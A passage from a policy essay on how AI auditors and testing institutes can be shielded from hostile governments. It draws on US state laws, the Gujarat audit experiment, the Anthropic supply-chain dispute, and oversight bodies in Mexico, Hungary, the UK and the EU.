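The Commissioner of Consumer Protection, whom the governor appoints, can suspend or revoke an organization's approval "in the commissioner's discretion" on any of five grounds. Four concern faults in the organization, such as misleading verifications or a lack of independence. The fifth is that the organization's participation is no longer "in the public interest", which is broad enough to cover an auditor whose findings embarrass the governor, so the commissioner can remove private auditors almost at will.

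Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification organizations. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires a legislative commission to examine whether a system of such organizations would be feasible and to report by November 1. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) records that the governor approved the bill on April 8, 2026. The original bill would have had the state's technology agency license the organizations, according to VPAP (2026), which tracks Virginia politics. Freedman therefore overstated the result when he wrote that Virginia had passed a bill establishing independent verification. His own organization, Fathom (2026), was more accurate in April, when it announced that the law directed an evaluation.

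| | Illinois | Connecticut | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, the largest ones, from 2028 | No | No program yet |
| Who accredits the auditor? | Nobody | The Commissioner of Consumer Protection | The study covers possible licensing by a state agency |
| Who pays the auditor? | The developer | The act does not say. Developers probably will. | Undecided |
| Who can revoke the accreditation? | Nobody, since there is none | The commissioner | Undecided |

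Illinois auditors have no accreditation for a governor to revoke, but that also means nobody can stop a lax auditor from working. Connecticut can remove bad auditors, but a hostile official could abuse that power to remove good ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Illinois rules resemble a system that worked badly in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But the plants chose and paid them. An audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

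In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. Of 473 plants in the regions around the two largest cities, they randomly assigned 233 to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work, while plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

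Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to make such false reports. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

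The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Higher pay alone, for example, would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and random checks alone would do little if a lenient auditor still won more business.

Illinois has banned fees that depend on the audit's result, but auditors know that a developer can still hire someone else the next year. The pressure to please the developer may be stronger than it was in Gujarat, because a firm that audits AI developers has very few possible customers. Publishing the report should help, since other experts can criticize a careless audit. But they will see only the redacted version, and they cannot repeat the auditor's work as easily as an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions.

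The fall in pollution also depended on government enforcement. The regulator punished serious violations, so plants had a reason to clean up once they expected auditors to report truthfully. If a hostile administration ignored every audit that found problems with an AI model, honest auditors would probably have less effect on developers' behavior.

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds and mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and inflated ratings helped cause the crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some securities,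 but the final law replaced this with a study. Issuers still generally choose who rates them.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that chose to join, and assign auditors to those developers. It argues that AI safety claims now rely entirely on tests by developers or by firms they select. This claim overlooks testing by the British and American governments, although that testing also depends on developers' cooperation.

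The clearinghouse would copy two important parts of the Gujarat reform, assigned auditors and pooled money. But the plants in Gujarat had to take part, whereas an AI developer that expected a harsh audit could stay out. Congress could require the largest developers to join, or make membership a condition of selling AI to the government.

A single federal clearinghouse would also give a hostile executive one place to apply pressure. Its head could send a strict auditor to a disfavored company and a lenient one to an ally, or withdraw accreditation from an auditing firm whose findings the president disliked. The Great American AI Act draft, which would let the testing center license auditors, has the same problem. A public lottery among qualified auditors would prevent biased assignments. Congress could make retaliatory withdrawals harder by listing the grounds for withdrawing accreditation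 and requiring a hearing first.

### How much power a private auditor may hold

Congress cannot solve the problem of a hostile executive by giving private auditors the government's power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest, objecting to private companies regulating their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which industry boards proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, which courts have since drawn from these cases, a private body may advise or assist the government, but an official must keep the final decision.

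The Supreme Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company helps calculate what telephone companies must pay into a fund for rural and low-income service. The justices upheld this arrangement by six votes to three, partly because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. Wilf-Townsend sees signs that the Court may enforce the doctrine more strictly.

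An auditor that tests models and publishes the results is clearly on the safe side of this line. Freedman makes the same point, comparing verification organizations to financial auditors and product-safety laboratories. The risk would grow if Congress banned the sale of any model without a private auditor's certificate and provided no way to review a refusal. Congress could fix that by letting developers appeal to a federal official who could decide the matter afresh. But a hostile executive could then use the appeal to approve a friend's dangerous model, so the doctrine limits how far private auditors can protect an oversight decision from the president.

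A court may treat a body as part of the government even if the law calls it private. Congress set up the board that oversees the auditors of public companies as a nonprofit corporation outside the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court nevertheless treated its members as government officers and struck down part of their protection against dismissal. Courts would probably treat an AI clearinghouse with similar power to discipline auditors the same way.

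### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 are the best available evidence on whether private status protects an organization from a hostile executive branch. Anthropic is an AI developer, not an auditor, but it is a private company whose leaders the president could not dismiss.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use them for every lawful purpose. Its position was defensible, since an army has good reason to avoid a supplier that can restrict how it fights. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought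 from another company.

In late February, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign companies. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Justice Department later told a court that the restrictions were much narrower. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports the Justice Department's assurance that defense contractors could still use Claude for their other work.

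Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the department had made two designations under different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without a fair process. She thought the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with the company were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

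Anthropic lost the case in Washington. In April the appeals court refused to pause the second designation. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that Anthropic faced only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a pause would have judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. On September 25, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the designation, holding that the department had enough reason to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk under a 2018 law. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

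### The June order on Fable and Mythos

The second action was faster and gave Anthropic less warning. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

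The department cited a national security concern without disclosing it. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five senators wrote that the concern turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. They accepted that the danger might have been real but objected to the secrecy and the lack of any published standard. Wilf-Townsend also thinks the government had clear reasons to worry about models that help with cyberattacks. The department restored Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. Private negotiations settled the matter, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

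Test results from outside auditors might have improved the public debate by helping people judge whether the jailbreak was serious. The government had not disclosed its evidence, and the only other account came from a company defending its own product. But auditors could not have stopped the order. A reader commenting on Freedman's article asks why an administration that overrode the developer's assessment would respect an auditor's. Freedman answers that auditors would earn credibility over time. That credibility may influence Congress and the public, but it gives auditors no way to make the executive act on their findings.

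### Pressure on an auditor

If an accredited private auditor reports that a new model gives serious help with cyberattacks, a president who is close to the model's developer cannot dismiss the auditor's director or order the firm to withdraw the report.

The administration could still hurt the firm in other ways. It could revoke a federal accreditation, cancel the firm's government contracts or withdraw its staff's security clearances. An order like the one in June could cut any foreign employees off from the models they test. The administration could also pressure developers, who might quietly choose another auditor next year.

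The auditor would have stronger legal protection than a government tester. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision, public employees have generally had no First Amendment protection for what they write as part of their official duties. A private auditor has that protection and can sue over retaliation, as Anthropic did. In that case, Lin suspended the first designation about a month after Hegseth's announcement, which is quick for a federal lawsuit.

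However, Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts for months, and it still lost in one of them. A firm of 30 people might run out of customers before a judge ruled. A statute could keep an auditor's accreditation in force until its appeal ends, except in an emergency that a court confirms within days. An auditor would also be safer if several governments accredited it separately. Connecticut's consumer protection department must evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, and the evaluation must consider a system in which states recognize each other's auditors. If each state decided separately whether to revoke approval, an auditor that lost it in one state could keep working in the others.

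## Constitutional and treaty protection in other countries

Most of the American safeguards described so far are ordinary statutes, which a later Congress can repeal. Some countries have written an oversight body into their constitution, or accepted a treaty that lets an outside court judge how they treat one. The United States is unlikely to do either for AI. Even the Federal Reserve's special protection depends on how the Supreme Court reads history, since the Constitution does not mention a central bank. But governments in Mexico and Hungary have attacked bodies with these stronger protections, which provides some evidence of how well the protections work.

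### Mexico's autonomous bodies

Mexico's constitution used to provide for several oversight bodies outside the president's ministries. INAI, the transparency institute, heard appeals when government offices refused requests for information. Cofece policed competition, and the IFT regulated telecommunications and broadcasting. Neither a presidential decree nor an ordinary act of Congress could close them.

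In February 2024 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed a constitutional amendment to abolish these three and four others, which regulated energy or evaluated education and social policy. An amendment needs two thirds of the votes in each chamber of Congress and the approval of most of the 32 state legislatures. López Obrador did not have enough votes, but in the June election his party, Morena, and its allies won almost three quarters of the seats in the lower house with about 55 percent of the vote.

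Mexico's ruling coalition was one Senate vote short of passing a constitutional amendment to dissolve independent oversight bodies, according to PYMNTS's *Mexican Lawmakers Advance Controversial Plan to Dissolve Independent Oversight Bodies*. Mexico News Daily's *Goodbye INAI* reports that the Senate later approved the amendment by 86 votes to 42, exactly the two thirds required. The lower house had passed it a week earlier with 13 votes to spare. Morena controlled most of the state legislatures, and 17 of them had approved the amendment by December 10, the smallest possible majority (La Silla Rota, 2024). The government published it on December 20, 30 days after the first vote. Mexican courts could not intervene, because an amendment passed that October had barred legal challenges to constitutional amendments.

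The coalition said it wanted to simplify the bureaucracy and reduce costs and corruption, according to International IDEA's *Transparency watchdog and other autonomous bodies are abolished* (2024). It also had a democratic argument, since López Obrador had published the plan four months before the election and voters could take it into account. Opponents, business groups and civil society organizations feared that the plan would concentrate power and weaken transparency, according to LatinNews' *Mexico bids farewell to autonomous agencies* (2024).

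Some of the seven bodies' work ended up closer to the president than the rest. Milenio (2024) reported that the energy and education ministries would take over from the bodies in their fields, and that INAI's work would go mainly to the anticorruption ministry. If one ministry refuses a person's request, that person therefore now appeals to another ministry. The evaluation of social policy went to the national statistics institute, which has constitutional autonomy. According to National Law Review's *Mexico Proposes Overhaul of Competition Authority in Constitutional Amendment* (2024), the amendment called for a new competition authority with its own assets and "technical/operational independence".

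Trade is probably one reason competition policy stayed more independent of the president. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada requires each country to maintain a competition authority, and weakening Mexico's could have caused a dispute with the United States, its largest customer. INAI had no comparable foreign support. It closed in March 2025, while Cofece and the IFT stayed open until October, after Congress had passed the laws to replace them.

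Constitutional status delayed the closures, because López Obrador could not carry them out during his own term. But an electoral system can turn a modest majority of votes into the two thirds of seats needed for an amendment. The US Constitution is much harder to amend, since three quarters of the states must agree, but that also makes it almost impossible to add an AI body to it.

### Hungary's data protection supervisor

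Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 with about 53 percent of the vote. It could therefore rewrite the constitution without any other party. Unlike Morena in Mexico, Fidesz governed a country bound by the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. He carried out prominent investigations into how the government handled personal data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. Parliament could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote and only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction or 90 days of neglecting his duties. Fidesz had the votes, but the government did not accuse Jóri of anything on the list.

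Hungary's Fidesz government abolished the office of the data protection supervisor. The country's new constitution took effect on January 1, 2012, and a transitional clause ended the supervisor's term the day before. A new authority took over his files, and the president appointed the prime minister's candidate, Attila Péterfalvi, to run it for nine years.

An EU directive required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence", which allowed the European Commission to sue Hungary. The Commission won at the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Case C-288/12. The Court accepted that a country may reorganize its data protection authority, but held that it must let the person in office finish the term. According to Peers (2014), a professor of EU law, the Court was worried about "prior compliance", meaning that an official who could lose the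 job at any time may start doing what the government wants without being told. Hungary also argued that its constitution prevented a remedy, but the Court replied that a member state cannot use its constitution to justify breaking EU law.

The ruling came 27 months after Jóri lost his job, when less than six months of his original term remained. The court declared that Hungary had broken the law but did not order a particular remedy. Privacy Laws & Business thought the decision implied that Jóri should return, but he received compensation instead and Péterfalvi stayed. Hungary had argued throughout that dismissing Péterfalvi to make room for Jóri would itself violate the authority's independence. The argument was self-serving but hard to answer, because the rule protects whoever holds the post.

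The Commission did more to protect the office than to help Jóri, mostly before the case reached court. The first version of Hungary's new law gave the president and prime minister a role in dismissing the authority's head on many grounds. The Commission objected on January 17, 2012, and parliament narrowed the grounds 11 weeks later. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, now allows such officials to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions of the job. The Hungarian office therefore had good legal protection, but the government had picked its head.

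Orbán's government could have foreseen that it would lose. A Hungarian research group, the Eötvös Károly Institute, had warned the government that the Commission would take action, according to HCLU's *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin*. If the penalty is a judgment two years later and some compensation, a government may decide that removing a critic is worth it.

### Hungary's Fiscal Council

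The same government dealt with its budget watchdog faster, and the Commission did not take the government to court over it. Hungary's Fiscal Council began work in 2009 under the economist George Kopits, with three members and several dozen analysts, who published their own studies of the budget. On November 8, 2010, the council reported that the draft budget did not show how the government had reached its main figures, although the council still expected the deficit to fall (MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency*).

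By the end of the year, Fidesz lawmakers had replaced the council with a new board that included the heads of the central bank and the state audit office. Kopits resigned early in 2011, citing an "evident cessation of trust", according to AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns*. In *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), a post on the blog Mainly Macro, an economist who studies such councils wrote that the government had "effectively abolished" the council.

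László Domokos, who ran the audit office and so sat on the new board, disagreed. In *Credibility and Flexibility*, he presented the changes as a stronger mandate for the council. Formally, he was right, because the new constitution mentions the council and requires its consent before parliament can adopt a budget, a power Kopits never had. But the new council lacked the old one's large staff of analysts, and a board can do little with a veto if nobody checks the figures for it. A hostile government could likewise give an AI testing body a place in the constitution and a vote on which models to approve, while dismissing the people who run the tests.

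The Commission could defend data protection in Jóri's court case because every member state had already agreed to have an independent authority for it. Kopits had no similar case because no EU law at the time required Hungary to have a fiscal council.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute still has no statute, so it has less legal protection than any of the bodies that Mexico and Hungary abolished. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The government's legislative program of May 2026 contained no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). That autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants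 to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan has since promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but the changes set out in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) concern matters such as incident reporting and the protection of hospitals and utilities, and none would give the institute a legal basis.

A prime minister can move the institute quickly, as happened in July 2026. Andy Burnham took office on July 20 and the next day broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on July 22 that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Parliament did not vote on the move. In September, ministers admitted that some other parts of the old department still had not been given a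 new one (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

Burnham does not appear hostile to the institute, and the move probably gave it more influence. On November 29 the institute wrote to Burnham, warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. He read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published all of it that afternoon (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), but a different prime minister could have kept it private.

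A hostile prime minister could also close the institute or replace its leaders within days. Parliament votes money to departments, and no law protects the institute's £66 million a year, so ministers could spend much of it on something else.

Foreign governments can also disrupt the institute's work, because it cannot compel companies to share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. The US government may reasonably want to see a dangerous American model first. But the request interrupted the institute's most important work, and changing the institute's status would not have prevented it. A legal duty to submit models before selling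 them in the UK would have given the developers a reason to refuse the White House.

Britain already has a better way to protect a watchdog that ministers dislike. *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits, 2011) compared Hungary's council with the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts. A 2011 act established that office, and the finance minister needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. Parliament could give the AI institute the same protection without the constitutional doubts that *Slaughter* created in the United States. But Parliament can repeal a statute by a simple majority, and in 2024 Labour won 63 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote. A government with such a majority could abolish the institute within months, although it would have to defend the decision in public.

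### The EU AI Office and national authorities

The EU AI Office has strong protection against national governments but little against the Commission. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and all 27 member states must agree to change the treaties. A national leader like Orbán or Trump therefore cannot dismiss the office's head. But the Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, and the office supervises general-purpose models using powers that the AI Act gives to the Commission. A hostile Commission could replace the office's head or move its staff to other work within days.

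The Commission could not remove its legal duties from the AI Act on its own. It would have to propose an amendment and win approval from the European Parliament and a large majority of member states, which usually takes more than a year. It could more easily leave the law in place and open no investigations. Parliament or a member state could then sue the Commission for failing to act, but judges generally give it considerable freedom to decide which cases to pursue.

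National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act. The act requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", which is weaker than the requirement of "complete independence" that helped the Commission win Jóri's case. It doesn't set a minimum term for the authorities' leaders or list grounds for dismissing them. Peers notes that Austria once broke the data protection directive merely because its authority was formally part of the civil service. By that standard, neither the UK institute nor the AI Office would count as independent.

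A member state can avoid this gap by giving AI oversight to its data protection authority, whose leaders already have the stricter protection against dismissal. However, data protection lawyers may know little about testing models.

| Body | What a hostile government could do | How quickly | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Close it, replace its leaders or spend its money elsewhere | Days | Public criticism |
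| EU AI Office | A hostile Commission could replace its head, reassign staff or open no cases. A single national government could do very little. | Days or weeks | The AI Act's duties, which usually take over a year to repeal |
| National authority under the AI Act | Reorganize it and appoint a new head | Weeks or months, depending on national law | A Commission lawsuit, which could take two years |

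### What an outside court can add

A domestic majority cannot dismiss the judges of an outside court or rewrite the treaty they apply. Jóri therefore had a ruling that his government could not overturn by changing its constitution, which no American inspector general has. The ruling also protects officials in 26 other countries, because it established that a government cannot lawfully cut short the term of an office's head by abolishing the office.

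Whether such a ruling also saves anyone's job depends largely on how fast the court acts. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age for its Supreme Court and forced out about a third of the judges. The Commission sued and asked the Court of Justice for an emergency order, and 17 days after the suit the Court told Poland to let the judges return. They went back to work within days, and parliament repealed the change before the end of the year. Poland's government was no friendlier to the EU than Hungary's, but the judges' posts had not yet gone to people with terms of their own. An AI official dismissed in similar circumstances would need the Commission to request an emergency order at once, before a successor was established in the post.

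Even a fast court can enforce only what the treaty covers. The court could not have saved Kopits's analysts, and it cannot choose a successor who will investigate the government. A large majority can usually wait for the incumbent's term to end and then lawfully appoint an ally.

Governments have so far agreed on little that would help AI testers outside the EU. The United States, the UK and the EU all signed a Council of Europe convention on AI in September 2024. It requires countries that ratify it to have independent and impartial oversight, but it leaves them to settle disputes by negotiation and lets them exempt national security. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to develop a global code on AI, according to Breese. G20 agreements are normally not binding, but the code could still be useful if it committed governments to let their testing bodies share results with one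 another, so that no single government could suppress them.
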